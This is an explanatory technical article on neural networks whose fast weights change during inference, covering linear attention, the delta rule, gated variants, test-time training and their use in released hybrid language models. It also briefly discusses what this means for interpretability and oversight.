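# Interpreting networks that rewrite their own weights during inference

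## Frozen weights, activations and weights that change during a run

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights, and in most systems they don't change afterwards, so a language model answers its millionth question with the same weights as its first. Some networks change part of their own weights while they process a document or a conversation, usually to store something about it, and normally discard the change at the end. This makes them harder to explain or oversee, because researchers developed most of their methods on models whose weights stay fixed.

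### Weights, activations and training

An activation is any number a network computes between its input and output. If a connection has a weight of 0.5 and receives an activation of 2, it passes on 1. A different input produces a different activation, which is multiplied by the same 0.5. A forward pass is one complete computation from input to output. A language model makes one for each token (a word or a piece of a word) it produces.

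During training, a program scores each output with a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. It then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss. A gradient step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

A language model's forward pass ends by producing a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Perplexity measures how well the probabilities fit a real text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next, so a model that gave each of them a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first's probability divided by the second's.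 It is zero when the two are identical, so it is useful for checking how much an intervention inside a model changed its predictions.

### Attention and its growing cache

The transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates two kinds of layer. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles each token separately, and an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens. Irie and Gershman (2025) describe the attention computation in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a key, a value and a query, which are roughly an address, the content to keep there, and an address to look up. The layer stores the new key and value alongside those of all earlier tokens. It then takes the dot product of the new query with every stored key, which gives a high score where the two vectors point the same way. Softmax turns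 the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the stored values, weighted by those numbers.

The stored keys and values are called the cache. After 100,000 tokens, it holds 100,000 keys and as many values for every attention head (a layer runs several heads side by side), and the model has to go through all of them for the next query. The total work therefore grows with the square of the text's length. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting recall as nearly lossless. Much of the interest in changing weights comes from the wish for a memory that needs less computation and stays the same size however long the text gets.

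### What researchers do with a frozen model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a network to a compiled computer program. The parameters, or weights, correspond to the program's binary code, and the activations correspond to the contents of memory while the program runs. Nobody can test a language model on every possible input, but its parameters are a finite description of what it does on all of them, so in principle a person could study the parameters instead.

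The main tools differ in how much they can establish, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) presents them as a progression. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it, and a powerful enough probe may have learned to compute the property itself.

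Activation patching tests whether a model uses an activation. Researchers run the model on a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower and record one activation. They then run it on the same prompt about the Colosseum and replace the corresponding activation with the recorded one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the patched component has a causal role. Patching in the other direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, tests whether the component is necessary.

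A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. The best-known example uses two attention heads to continue repeated text. The first head adds information about the previous token to each token. The second uses that information to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared, and copies it. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes "circuit" as a fuzzy term, since almost every part of a model contributes a bit to almost everything.

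Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders partly address this. These small auxiliary networks learn to reconstruct a vector of activations from a few entries in a much larger dictionary, in the hope that each entry will represent one recognisable thing.

In all this work, the weights stay fixed while the researcher varies the input. Kendiukhov likens it to studying the anatomy of a mature organism, and contrasts it with developmental interpretability, which compares copies of a model saved at different points in training. A network whose weights still change after training fits neither description very well.

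### Slow weights, fast weights and episodes

The idea of a variable intermediate between activations and weights is older than the transformer. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) objected that researchers had largely limited themselves to those two kinds, with "no good reason for this restriction", when biological synapses change on many timescales. They also argued that a matrix can store more than the vector of activations a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. With 1,000 units, the vector holds about 1,000 numbers, while a matrix connecting the units to each other holds a million. In one of their tests, the network received a string of letter-digit pairs, then one of the letters, and had to produce its digit. With 20 recurrent units, a standard recurrent network (an LSTM) got 61% of the answers wrong, and a network with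 an added fast-weight matrix got under 2% wrong. With 100 units neither made any errors, so the matrix helped here mostly by adding memory capacity.

Slow weights are parameters learned in ordinary training that stay fixed while the model is in use. Fast weights are parameters that the network itself changes while it processes an input. An episode is one continuous use of a model, such as processing a document, holding a conversation or carrying out an agent's task. Fast weights normally return to their starting values when the episode ends.

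*Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) defines fast and slow the same way, but usage varies. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) describes some methods as changing "the same slow parameters" at test time, though those parameters are fast by the definition above. Whether a parameter is fast or slow depends on what happens to it in a given system, so the same type of layer can be either. In Tandon and colleagues' language model, each block in the last quarter contains two MLP layers. One changes as the model processes text, while the other stays fixed to preserve what the model learned in training.

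The known cases differ in how long a change lasts and in what makes it.

| What makes the change | One token or one prediction | One episode | Several sessions | For good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed formula | Attention scores, if they count as weights | Linear-attention layers; the fast-weight matrix of Ba and colleagues | The same matrix, if an operator saves and reloads it | – |
| A gradient step | Test-time training with a reset after each prediction | Test-time training on a long document | Test-time training that nobody resets between uses | Hourly fine-tuning of a chatbot on new text |
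| Another network, or another part of the same one | Gated layers, in which one branch rescales another | Weights that a hypernetwork generates for one document | Generated weights that an operator stores and reuses | Generated weights that an operator merges into the model |
| The model's own reasoning | – | Training on practice problems that a model invents for the task at hand | Self-made edits that stay in one user's or agent's copy | Self-made edits that become part of the model |

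Some of these entries stretch the definition. Tandon and colleagues remark that one can view any network with a gate as having fast weights, which would include almost every recent transformer. Hourly fine-tuning of a chatbot is ordinary training done often, since it changes the weights between uses and gives every user the same new model.

The rows also overlap. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) notes that one popular formula for updating a linear-attention layer is mathematically the same as a gradient step on a small regression problem. The bottom row is defined by who or what chooses the content of a change, so it can include changes carried out by gradient steps. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, belongs there because a language model generates easier variants of each test problem for the system to practise on, although reinforcement learning then changes the weights.

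*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts components by their number of updates per data point. In an ordinary transformer, it puts the MLP layers at zero and attention at infinity. But update frequency doesn't determine how long information lasts. A matrix can change at every token and still hold traces of something from 10,000 tokens back, and the lifetime of those traces is what matters for oversight. There is also some practical incentive to make traces last longer. Tandon and colleagues cite work on a robot that kept training on the video stream of its workstation, where leaving out the reset gave a much larger improvement.

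Fast weights raise two questions. The first is whether anyone can trace a computation that runs through them. Suppose a model reads a contract, stores the delivery date from page 2 in temporary weights, and answers a question about that date on page 90. The slow weights may show how the model stores and retrieves information, but they don't contain the date. The second question is about oversight. If the parameters in use at token 50,000 differ from the ones testers examined before release, what did the tests establish, and what can a monitor still catch or undo during an episode?

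### Is a changing matrix a weight or an activation?

A linear-attention layer is a good test of whether something that changes during a run can simply be called an activation. If so, nothing new has happened, since activations always change. The layer replaces the growing cache with one matrix of fixed size, W_t. Each token adds a multiple of v kᵀ to the matrix, where k is the token's key and v its value, and the layer's output for a query q is W_t q.

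W_t can reasonably be called an activation, because the network computes it from the input and it is gone when the input ends. *Two-State Dynamical Synapses as a Physical Substrate for Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) describes networks whose synapses have both a short-term and a long-term state. It lists the short-term state, like neural activity, as evolving during inference but not persisting across examples. The long-term state persists across examples but does not evolve during inference.

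Ba and colleagues also showed that multiplying a vector by their fast-weight matrix gives exactly the same result as comparing it with every stored past vector and adding those up in proportion to the match, with older ones counting less. They noted that for short sequences, it takes less computation never to build the matrix. A program written that way stores a list of past activations, even though its equations describe fast weights.

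W_t can be called a weight because of what it does. Olah describes a parameter as something that determines how earlier activations affect later ones, and W_t does that to every query. The boundary with ordinary layers is also gradual. Behrouz and colleagues point out that if training also sets the matrix's starting value, the layer amounts to an ordinary MLP layer that can adapt to its input. As the writes get smaller, W_t approaches a plain frozen weight, with no obvious point at which it stops being an activation. In the 760-million-parameter version of the model by Tandon and colleagues, the part that changes consists of 88 million numbers in regular MLP layers, the kind of layer in which earlier work located much of a transformer's factual knowledge. It is strange to call those numbers activations, though Tandon and colleagues do say that one can regard the whole system as a recurrent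 network with those layers as its hidden state.

Irie and Gershman use three classes instead of the two above: variables that last a single step, temporary state, and parameters that stay fixed after training. They count the fast-weight matrix as temporary state, along with the hidden vector of an older recurrent network and the transformer's cache. This classification seems better, and it removes most of the disagreement. The same ambiguity exists in software, where an interpreter loads a script as data, but someone who wants to know what the computer will do next reads it as a program.

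W_t is not easy to study, even if it is called an activation. Researchers can patch the whole matrix, but a 128 by 128 matrix has 16,384 entries, each a mixture of contributions from many tokens, and the matrix's effect depends on later queries. The slow weights still determine how every write depends on the text, and anyone who has them and the full text can recompute W_t, so calling W_t a weight does not mean that the tested model has been replaced.

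Like the cache, W_t is temporary, depends on the input, and can alter what a model does later in a conversation. But the cache has a separate entry for each token, so an investigator can delete the entry for token 312 and see what changes. W_t holds only the sum of all the tokens' contributions, so removing one requires at least a record of the update that token produced.

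## Fast weights and linear attention

Linear attention has two origins. From the 1980s on, a few researchers wanted neural networks whose connections could change during use. Around 2020, others wanted a form of attention that needed less computation for long texts. Both groups developed the same method for writing to and reading from a matrix.

### A network that programs another

By the early 1980s, some researchers saw fixed connections as a limitation of neural networks. Irie and Gershman trace this objection to von der Malsburg, who in 1981 defined the effective strength of a connection as a slowly changing weight multiplied by a quickly changing one. In 1987, Hinton and Plaut instead added the two weights and gave them different learning rates. The same gradient descent trained both sets together, and the network did not compute the quick changes from its input, so neither set counts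 as fast weights in the present sense.

Schmidhuber supplied the missing part in 1991 and 1992. A slow network receives each input and computes a change to the weights of a second, fast network. Ordinary training adjusts the slow network, which thereby learns which changes are useful. According to Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, no earlier network had learned by gradient descent to make such changes. (Schmidhuber is of course an interested party here.)

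This is difficult in practice because weight matrices are large. To change every entry of a 128 by 128 matrix separately, the slow network would need to output 16,384 numbers per input. Schmidhuber instead had it output two vectors of 128 numbers, v and k, and multiplied them to get the matrix v kᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. Every row is therefore a multiple of k, which means the matrix has rank 1.

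Adding v kᵀ to a matrix stores v under the address k. Researchers had built associative memories from such products for decades, but they chose by hand which patterns to associate, whereas Schmidhuber's slow network learns to produce the keys and values. The 1992 version differed from today's layers in two details. It passed the matrix through an activation function after each write, and it read the matrix with the input instead of a separate query.

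Schmidhuber described a recurrent version with "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993. Ba and colleagues (2016) used this kind of fast-weight matrix, with the network's hidden state as both key and value, and noticed that reading it amounted to a form of attention. In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues derived a version of the transformer that runs with a fixed-size matrix. Schlag and colleagues then pointed out that this was Schmidhuber's design, apart from a normalising step. Irie and Gershman find the same algebra in work on kernel machines from 1964.

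### Removing the softmax

The derivation takes a few lines. Let K_t be the matrix whose columns are the keys of the first t tokens, and V_t the matrix of their values. Ordinary attention computes

y_t = V_t softmax(K_tᵀ q_t)

where K_tᵀ q_t is a list of t scores, one for each stored key. Without the softmax, only multiplications are left, and one can group them either way:

y_t = V_t (K_tᵀ q_t) = (V_t K_tᵀ) q_t

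The grouping in the middle needs every stored key for every new query. The one on the right multiplies values and keys first, and the size of that product doesn't depend on t. With the softmax in place, this regrouping is impossible, because the softmax acts on the scores before they meet the values. The product V_t K_tᵀ is the sum of v kᵀ over all tokens so far. Call it W_t, and separate out the newest term:

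W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ  and  y_t = W_t q_t

This is an exact equality. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the cache outgrows W_t at the 65th token.

The same output is also a sum over past tokens:

y_t = (k_1 · q_t) v_1 + (k_2 · q_t) v_2 + … + (k_t · q_t) v_t

Each token contributes its value multiplied by the dot product of its key and the current query. With the keys and values recorded, one can therefore compute exactly how much each token added to a given read. Unlike the weights in ordinary attention, these multipliers can be negative and don't have to sum to 1.

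However, removing the softmax makes it harder to retrieve a single stored value. Suppose a query's dot product is 1 with one stored key and 0.6 with another. Without the softmax, the output contains the first value once and the second 0.6 times. Multiplying the query by ten changes these amounts to 10 and 6, but their proportions stay the same. With the softmax, scores of 10 and 6 become weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the layer returns almost only the first value. Irie and Gershman conclude from the equivalence that, without such sharp retrieval, a cache that grows forever is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size.

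Katharopoulos and colleagues partly replaced the softmax by passing keys and queries through a function that makes every entry positive, then dividing the output by the sum of the scores so that the weights again added up to 1. The regrouping still works if the layer also keeps a running sum of the keys. Their model performed well below an ordinary transformer. Later designs dropped the division, which turned out to be unnecessary, and improved mostly by changing how the layer writes to its fast weights.

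During training, most software splits the text into chunks, compares the tokens within each chunk directly, as attention does, and updates the matrix W_t only once per chunk. The outputs are the same as if it updated the matrix at every token, but a researcher who wants the matrix as it stood after token 312 may have to compute it separately.

### How much the matrix can hold

Suppose every key has length 1, as in most current designs. Reading the matrix with a stored key returns that key's value, plus every other stored value multiplied by the dot product of its key with this one. Retrieval is exact for any set of values only if all those dot products are zero, meaning the keys are at right angles to each other. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d such keys, so Schlag and colleagues conclude that a layer which stores more than d associations will make retrieval errors. With 128-dimensional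 keys, a layer that writes at every token reaches this limit in the first paragraph or two.

Errors increase gradually as more pairs are stored. If keys point in random directions in d dimensions, the dot product of any two is typically around 1/√d, or 0.09 for 128 dimensions. If the values are also unrelated, the unwanted ones partly cancel, and after n writes their sum is about √(n/d) times as long as a single value. With 128 dimensions, 13 stored pairs produce noise about a third as large as the signal, and 128 pairs produce about as much noise as signal. A trained model can do better by giving unrelated things very different keys, and it has many heads and layers, each with its own matrix. Even so, a read from a long text normally returns a mixture of stored values.

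### The delta rule

The additive rule has a second problem, which is that it cannot replace anything. Schlag and colleagues therefore borrowed an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960:

W_t = W_(t−1) + β (v − W_(t−1) k) kᵀ

The layer first reads what the memory already returns for the new key, W_(t−1) k. It subtracts this from the new value and writes only the difference. The number β, normally between 0 and 1, is the write strength, and the slow weights compute it from the token. If the key has length 1, a later read of the same key returns a blend of old and new, with β as the share of the new value. (The delta rule is also a gradient step, which connects it to test-time training.)

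A small example shows the difference. The keys k1 = (1, 0) and k2 = (0.6, 0.8) overlap, with a dot product of 0.6, and their values are v1 = (1, 0) and v2 = (0, 1). The matrix starts at zero and β is 1.

| Writes, in order | Read with | Ideal answer | Additive rule | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 at k1, then v2 at k2 | k1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.6) |
| v1 at k1, then v2 at k2 | k2 | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) | (0, 1) |
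| v1 at k1, then v2 at k1 | k1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the first two rows, the additive rule treats both pairs alike, and each read returns the correct value plus 0.6 of the other. With the delta rule, the layer reads k2 before the second write and gets (0.6, 0), left over from v1. It then writes the difference from v2, (−0.6, 1), so that k2 returns exactly (0, 1). Because k1 overlaps with k2, this write also removes part of v1, and the result for k1 is 0.70 from the ideal, compared with 0.60 under the additive rule. The delta rule guarantees an exact read only for the newest pair, and reads of older pairs become less accurate where their keys overlap with the new one.

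The third row shows the case the rule is designed for. If a contract gives a delivery date and a later clause amends it, a layer that stores both dates under the same key should return the amended one, but with the additive rule it returns their sum.

Some versions allow β up to 2. Writing v2 over v1 with β = 2 makes the key return (−1, 2), which overshoots the new value and reverses the old one. Irie and Gershman explain that raising the limit on β enlarges the range of computations the layer can perform. In practice, it may matter little for language models.

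### Forget gates and the family of updates

A simpler way to make room is to shrink the whole matrix before each write. Mamba-2, which came out of separate research on state space models, multiplies the old matrix by a forget gate α between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token. At a constant α of 0.99, a write keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. A gate near 0 clears the memory at once, which could be useful when a new document begins.

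The forget gate affects every association in a head equally, while the delta rule edits one direction. Gated DeltaNet uses both. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each dimension of the key its own forget gate, so some columns of W_t can fade within a sentence while others last for the whole text. In these models, β controls both how much old content the layer erases and how much new content it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) replaces β with separate sets of gates for erasing and writing.

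All of these are variations on one update. In the table, M is what remains of the old matrix after forgetting, D is a diagonal matrix with one forget gate per key dimension, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors a, b and w contain gates that the slow weights compute from the token.

| Layer | Old matrix after forgetting (M) | New matrix W_t |
|---|---|---|
| Additive linear attention | W_(t−1) | M + v kᵀ |
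| DeltaNet | W_(t−1) | M + β (v − M k) kᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | α W_(t−1) | M + v kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | α W_(t−1) | M + β (v − M k) kᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | W_(t−1) D | M + β (v − M k) kᵀ |
| RWKV-7 | W_(t−1) D | M − (W_(t−1) κ)(a ⊙ κ)ᵀ + v kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | W_(t−1) D | M + (w ⊙ v − M (b ⊙ k)) kᵀ |

RWKV-7 differs from the others because it erases at one address, κ, and writes at another, k. Gated DeltaNet-2 becomes KDA when all the entries of b and w equal the same number β, and it becomes Gated DeltaNet when all the forget gates are also equal.

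Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared most of these rules in models with 1.3 billion parameters, the same training data and matrices of the same size. In one set of tests, the model had to retrieve a piece of information hidden in a long text when asked for it at the end. When the text was 4,000 tokens long and also contained similar items under other keys, Mamba-2 found the right one 21% of the time, Gated DeltaNet and KDA 28%, and Gated DeltaNet-2 38%. The ranking changed on other tests. On the easiest test at 8,000 tokens, twice the training length, Gated DeltaNet scored 98% and KDA 71%, although KDA has finer gates. On another test at 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 61% and Gated DeltaNet-2 only 32%.

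Their evidence for the delta correction itself is more convincing. They trained a version that added new values without first reading what was stored, keeping the same number of parameters and equally fine gates. It predicted ordinary text almost as well, with a perplexity of 16.3 against 15.9, but scored 7.6, 17.7 and 6.9 percentage points lower on three retrieval tests. They also tried the wider range for erasing, up to 2, and found no consistent gain.

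Results from other comparisons are mixed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that, at 350 million parameters, a hybrid model with KDA predicted text best, but a model made only of Gated DeltaNet layers trained fastest. Irie and Gershman mention unpublished experiments in which forgetting hurt performance in some games, so a gate that helps with language may not help elsewhere.

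### Following one token through later writes

Gates and corrections complicate the sum over past tokens, but it still exists. Every rule in the table has the form

W_t = W_(t−1) A_t + (gated value) kᵀ

where A_t is a matrix that depends on the current token's keys and gates. For additive linear attention, A_t is the identity matrix I, which changes nothing. For Mamba-2 it is α I, and for Gated DeltaNet it is α (I − β k kᵀ). The value that token τ wrote therefore reaches the output at token t multiplied by a single number:

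k_τᵀ A_(τ+1) A_(τ+2) … A_t q_t

A token's weight in the output is the dot product of the query with the token's key, after the forgetting and erasure from all later tokens have been applied to that key. In Mamba-2, this is the original dot product times all the later forget gates. In the first row of the two-key example, the delta rule gives v1 a weight of 0.64 and v2 a weight of 0.6, which is why the answer was (0.64, 0.6).

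That number leaves out what a token erased. Without the second write in the example, querying with k1 would return (1, 0), so the second write's whole effect was (−0.36, 0.6). It added 0.6 of v2 and removed 0.36 of v1. Deleting any one write removes from the output the correction that its token actually added to the matrix, multiplied by the A matrices of all later tokens and then applied to the query. For the first write in the example, this is (0.64, 0). Subtracting the (1, 0) that the write originally stored would remove too much, because the second token had already erased part of it.

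Within one layer, a record of each token's keys, value and gates is therefore enough to account for a read exactly, but it is less clear what that account means for the whole model. In every layer but the first, the vector used to compute a key already contains information from earlier tokens. Many of these layers also blend each key and value with those of the few tokens just before. The contribution of token 312 thus reflects whatever the model had assembled at that position, which may include a name from token 40. Deleting a write in one layer also changes the inputs to later layers, and therefore their writes.

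### Use in released models

Fast weights of this kind are now common in large open-weight language models. Nearly all the models that use them are hybrids, which keep some softmax-attention layers. The counts below for Qwen, Kimi, GLM, Ling and Nemotron 3 come from work by the machine-learning writer Raschka, including the posts *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* and *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. IBM and NVIDIA published the figures for Granite 4.0 and Nemotron-H.

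| Model | Layers with a fixed-size state | Softmax-attention layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 | 3 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 3 to 1 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 KDA | 7 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 KDA | 24, sparse | 2.9 to 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 KDA | 11, sparse | 3.1 to 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | 3.8 to 1 |
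| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 | 5 to 1 |
| Nemotron-H (8 billion parameters) | 24 Mamba-2 | 4 | 6 to 1 |
| Ling 2.5 | Lightning Attention | – | 7 to 1 |
| Granite 4.0 (hybrid versions) | Mamba-2 | – | 9 to 1 |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model when Moonshot released it in July 2026. K3.1 Pro followed in November with the same 69 KDA layers. Its other 24 layers use sparse attention, in which each query attends to at most 2,048 selected tokens instead of the whole text.

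Alibaba's Qwen models have also used the Gated DeltaNet hybrid in every generation from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), which describes the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an early preview of Qwen4's architecture. One in every four of that model's layers used full attention until its developers switched them to sparse attention late in training, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The first open Qwen4 model came out in December.

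Using softmax attention in about one quarter of the layers seems to have become the usual choice for hybrid models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts seven hybrids from 2026, with a median share of one in four. The reason is probably that softmax layers improve recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) tested ratios of linear to softmax layers from 24 to 1 down to 3 to 1. Models with more softmax layers recalled details from long texts better, but general language performance hardly changed.

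Hatamizadeh and colleagues' results give an idea of the size of this effect. On six tasks that require finding information in a text, their models with only fixed-size states averaged between 27% and 30%, compared with 38% for a transformer and between 39% and 42% for hybrids. The texts were at most 2,000 tokens long and the hybrids' attention layers covered 2,000 tokens, so the hybrids had direct access to practically the whole text.

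Developers replace some softmax layers to reduce memory use and generate text faster. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a cache up to 75% smaller, as expected from removing it in about three layers out of four. With a million tokens of context, the model generated text up to six times as fast as a comparable model with full attention. The paper also reports that the model performed better after identical training, so at least in its tests, using fewer softmax layers did not reduce quality.

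Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their designs, so those models may or may not contain such layers. In the open hybrids, the mix of layer types makes it harder to tell where a fact is stored. When Kimi K3 answers a question on page 90 about a date on page 2, the date may come from one of the 69 layers with fast weights, from the caches of the 24 softmax layers, or from both. The softmax layers can still look up the original tokens, so a correct answer alone is not evidence that the fast weights held the date.

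## Test-time training

Test-time training (TTT) updates some of a model's parameters by taking gradient steps on the input the model is processing. Tandon and colleagues define it as any training that sets up a potentially different learning problem for each input, which excludes fine-tuning a chatbot every hour.

The term "test-time training" covers two different practices. Some developers build a layer whose state is itself a small model, which the layer trains on every sequence it reads. Others take a finished model and fine-tune its own parameters, or a small add-on to them, on the input before it answers. A network with the special layer undergoes these updates throughout its ordinary training, so its other parts learn to rely on them, whereas a finished model usually hasn't been trained this way. Some recent designs fall in between, updating an ordinary model's own weights but first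 training it to make good use of the updates.

### One layer, step by step

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built two such layers, TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP. Each contains a small model f, whose weights W are the layer's fast weights. For every token, the layer does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's vector by three slow matrices to get a key k, a value v and a query q.
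2. It runs the small model on the key and measures how far the output is from the value. This is the inner loss, ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖².
3. It takes one gradient step, W_t = W_(t−1) − η ∇ℓ(W_(t−1)), where η is the step size.
4. It runs the updated model on the query, and f(q; W_t) is the layer's output.

The layer needs no external labels, since it computes both the key and the value from the token. Suppose f has a single weight, which starts at 0, and the layer should store the value 3 under the key 1. The gradient is −6, so a step size of 0.25 moves the weight to 1.5. A query of 1 now returns 1.5, and a second identical token would raise that to 2.25.

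In TTT-Linear, f multiplies its input by a square matrix. In TTT-MLP, f is a two-layer network with a hidden layer four times as wide as its input. Both versions then normalise the result and add the input back to it.

### From gradient steps to the delta rule

Without the normalisation and the added input, the linear version is f(k; W) = W k. The gradient of its squared error is

∇ℓ = 2 (W k − v) kᵀ

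and putting this into the gradient step gives

W_t = W_(t−1) + 2η (v − W_(t−1) k) kᵀ

This is the delta rule, with a write strength β of 2η. In the one-weight example, β was 0.5, so the weight moved half of the remaining distance each time.

Another possible inner loss is the negative dot product of the value and the output, ℓ(W) = −v · (W k). It falls as the output points more strongly in the direction of v. Its gradient is −v kᵀ, so the step becomes

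W_t = W_(t−1) + η v kᵀ

which is the additive write of plain linear attention. W has dropped out of the gradient, so the layer never checks what it has already stored.

Squared error can also lead to the additive write. If the layer computes every gradient at a starting matrix of zero instead of the latest matrix, its prediction is always zero and the error is always −v. Sun and colleagues prove that with a step size of 1/2, the outputs are then identical to those of linear attention. Where a layer computes its gradients can therefore matter as much as which loss it uses. A forget gate fits the same scheme, because it shrinks the old matrix before each step, which is known in optimisation as weight decay. On this view, the Gated DeltaNet layers in Alibaba's Qwen models already do test-time training, though few people would describe them that way.

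The correspondence ends when f is nonlinear. In a two-layer memory, each token still makes a rank-1 change to each matrix, but that change depends on the current contents of both matrices, and a query passes through a nonlinear function. The output is no longer a sum with one term for each past token. Someone with a full record of keys, values and step sizes can replay the layer exactly but can't divide its output among the tokens in the same way.

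### What the outer loop trains

The updates to W form the inner loop. The outer loop is ordinary training of the slow weights on next-token prediction, with the inner loop running. Since the predictions depend on weights that the inner loop's gradient steps produced, the outer loop has to differentiate through those steps, which means taking gradients of gradients.

The outer loop trains the three matrices that produce keys, values and queries, so it determines what the memory is trained to store. It also trains the starting weights W_0, which are the same for every sequence, and a formula that computes the step size from each token. In TTT-Linear the step size lies between 0 and 1, so the network can learn to write some tokens strongly and almost ignore others. Only the inner loop continues after developers release the model.

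Sun and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a model with 125 million parameters. The version equivalent to linear attention had a perplexity of 15.23. Normalisation and the added input reduced this to 14.05. Computing fresh gradients every 16 tokens, instead of once for the whole 2,048-token text, reduced it to 12.35. Learned step sizes reduced it to 11.99, and changing the surrounding architecture reduced it to 11.09. Learning the starting weights made perplexity slightly worse by itself, but the later versions did not train stably without it.

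### Momentum, chunks and deeper memories

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, treat the gradient as a measure of surprise, since it is large when the memory predicts a value badly. They worried that after one very surprising token, the gradients for the next few might be too small to store the details that follow. Their update therefore includes momentum, a running total of recent gradients:

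S_t = μ_t S_(t−1) − η_t ∇ℓ(W_(t−1))

W_t = α_t W_(t−1) + S_t

The network computes the momentum factor μ, the step size η and the forget gate α from the current token. The memory works alongside attention over a limited window, as extra context for the attention, as a separate layer, or as a parallel branch.

In *Titans*, momentum spreads one token's write over many later tokens. With a constant momentum coefficient μ of 0.9 and no forgetting, only a tenth of a token's eventual effect is in the weights right after that token. Comparing the weights before and after a token would therefore mostly show gradients from earlier tokens, and clearing the memory means clearing the momentum state S as well as the weights W. *Titans Revisited* (2025), which reimplements the model, reports that missing code and several under-specified choices made the original results difficult to reproduce.

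Updating the fast weights every few tokens leaves most of a graphics processor idle. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) cites hardware use often below 5%. LaCT, short for large-chunk test-time training, instead adds up the loss over a chunk of hundreds or thousands of tokens and updates once at the end. The model processes the whole chunk with the old fast weights, which contain nothing about that chunk, so it needs a sliding window of softmax attention to use information from within it.

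LaCT also averages the momentum factors within a chunk, and *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* describes a way to keep each token's own factors without losing speed. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, replacing the individual momentum and forgetting factors with averages cut retrieval of a hidden passkey from 96% to 25%. Perplexity and average benchmark accuracy hardly changed, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the drop in retrieval. LaCT itself retrieved the passkey every time at the training length of about 2,000 tokens and failed only on longer texts, so averaging alone can't explain its failures. At 16,000 tokens, it retrieved the passkey 3% of the time, compared with 94% for the new method.

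In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) varied the parts of a TTT layer separately. The table gives validation losses (lower is better) for models with 160 million parameters.

| Change to the layer | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Step sizes start near 0.001 instead of near 1 | 3.304 | 3.038 |
| Add a forget gate | 3.201 | 3.038 |
| Add a nonlinear function after the matrix | 3.038 | 3.021 |
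| Use the dot-product loss instead of squared error | 3.038 | 3.038 |
| Use absolute error instead of squared error | 3.038 | 3.267 |
| Add a second matrix to the memory | 3.038 | 3.127 |

The tie between squared error and the dot product is surprising, given how much the delta correction helped retrieval in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' models. One possible reason is that these layers updated every 256 tokens, so the correction could only account for what the memory held at the start of each chunk. Similar loss also doesn't guarantee similar recall. In tests of extracting facts from a text, squared error scored two to three percentage points higher than the dot product at 1.45 billion parameters, but slightly lower at 410 million.

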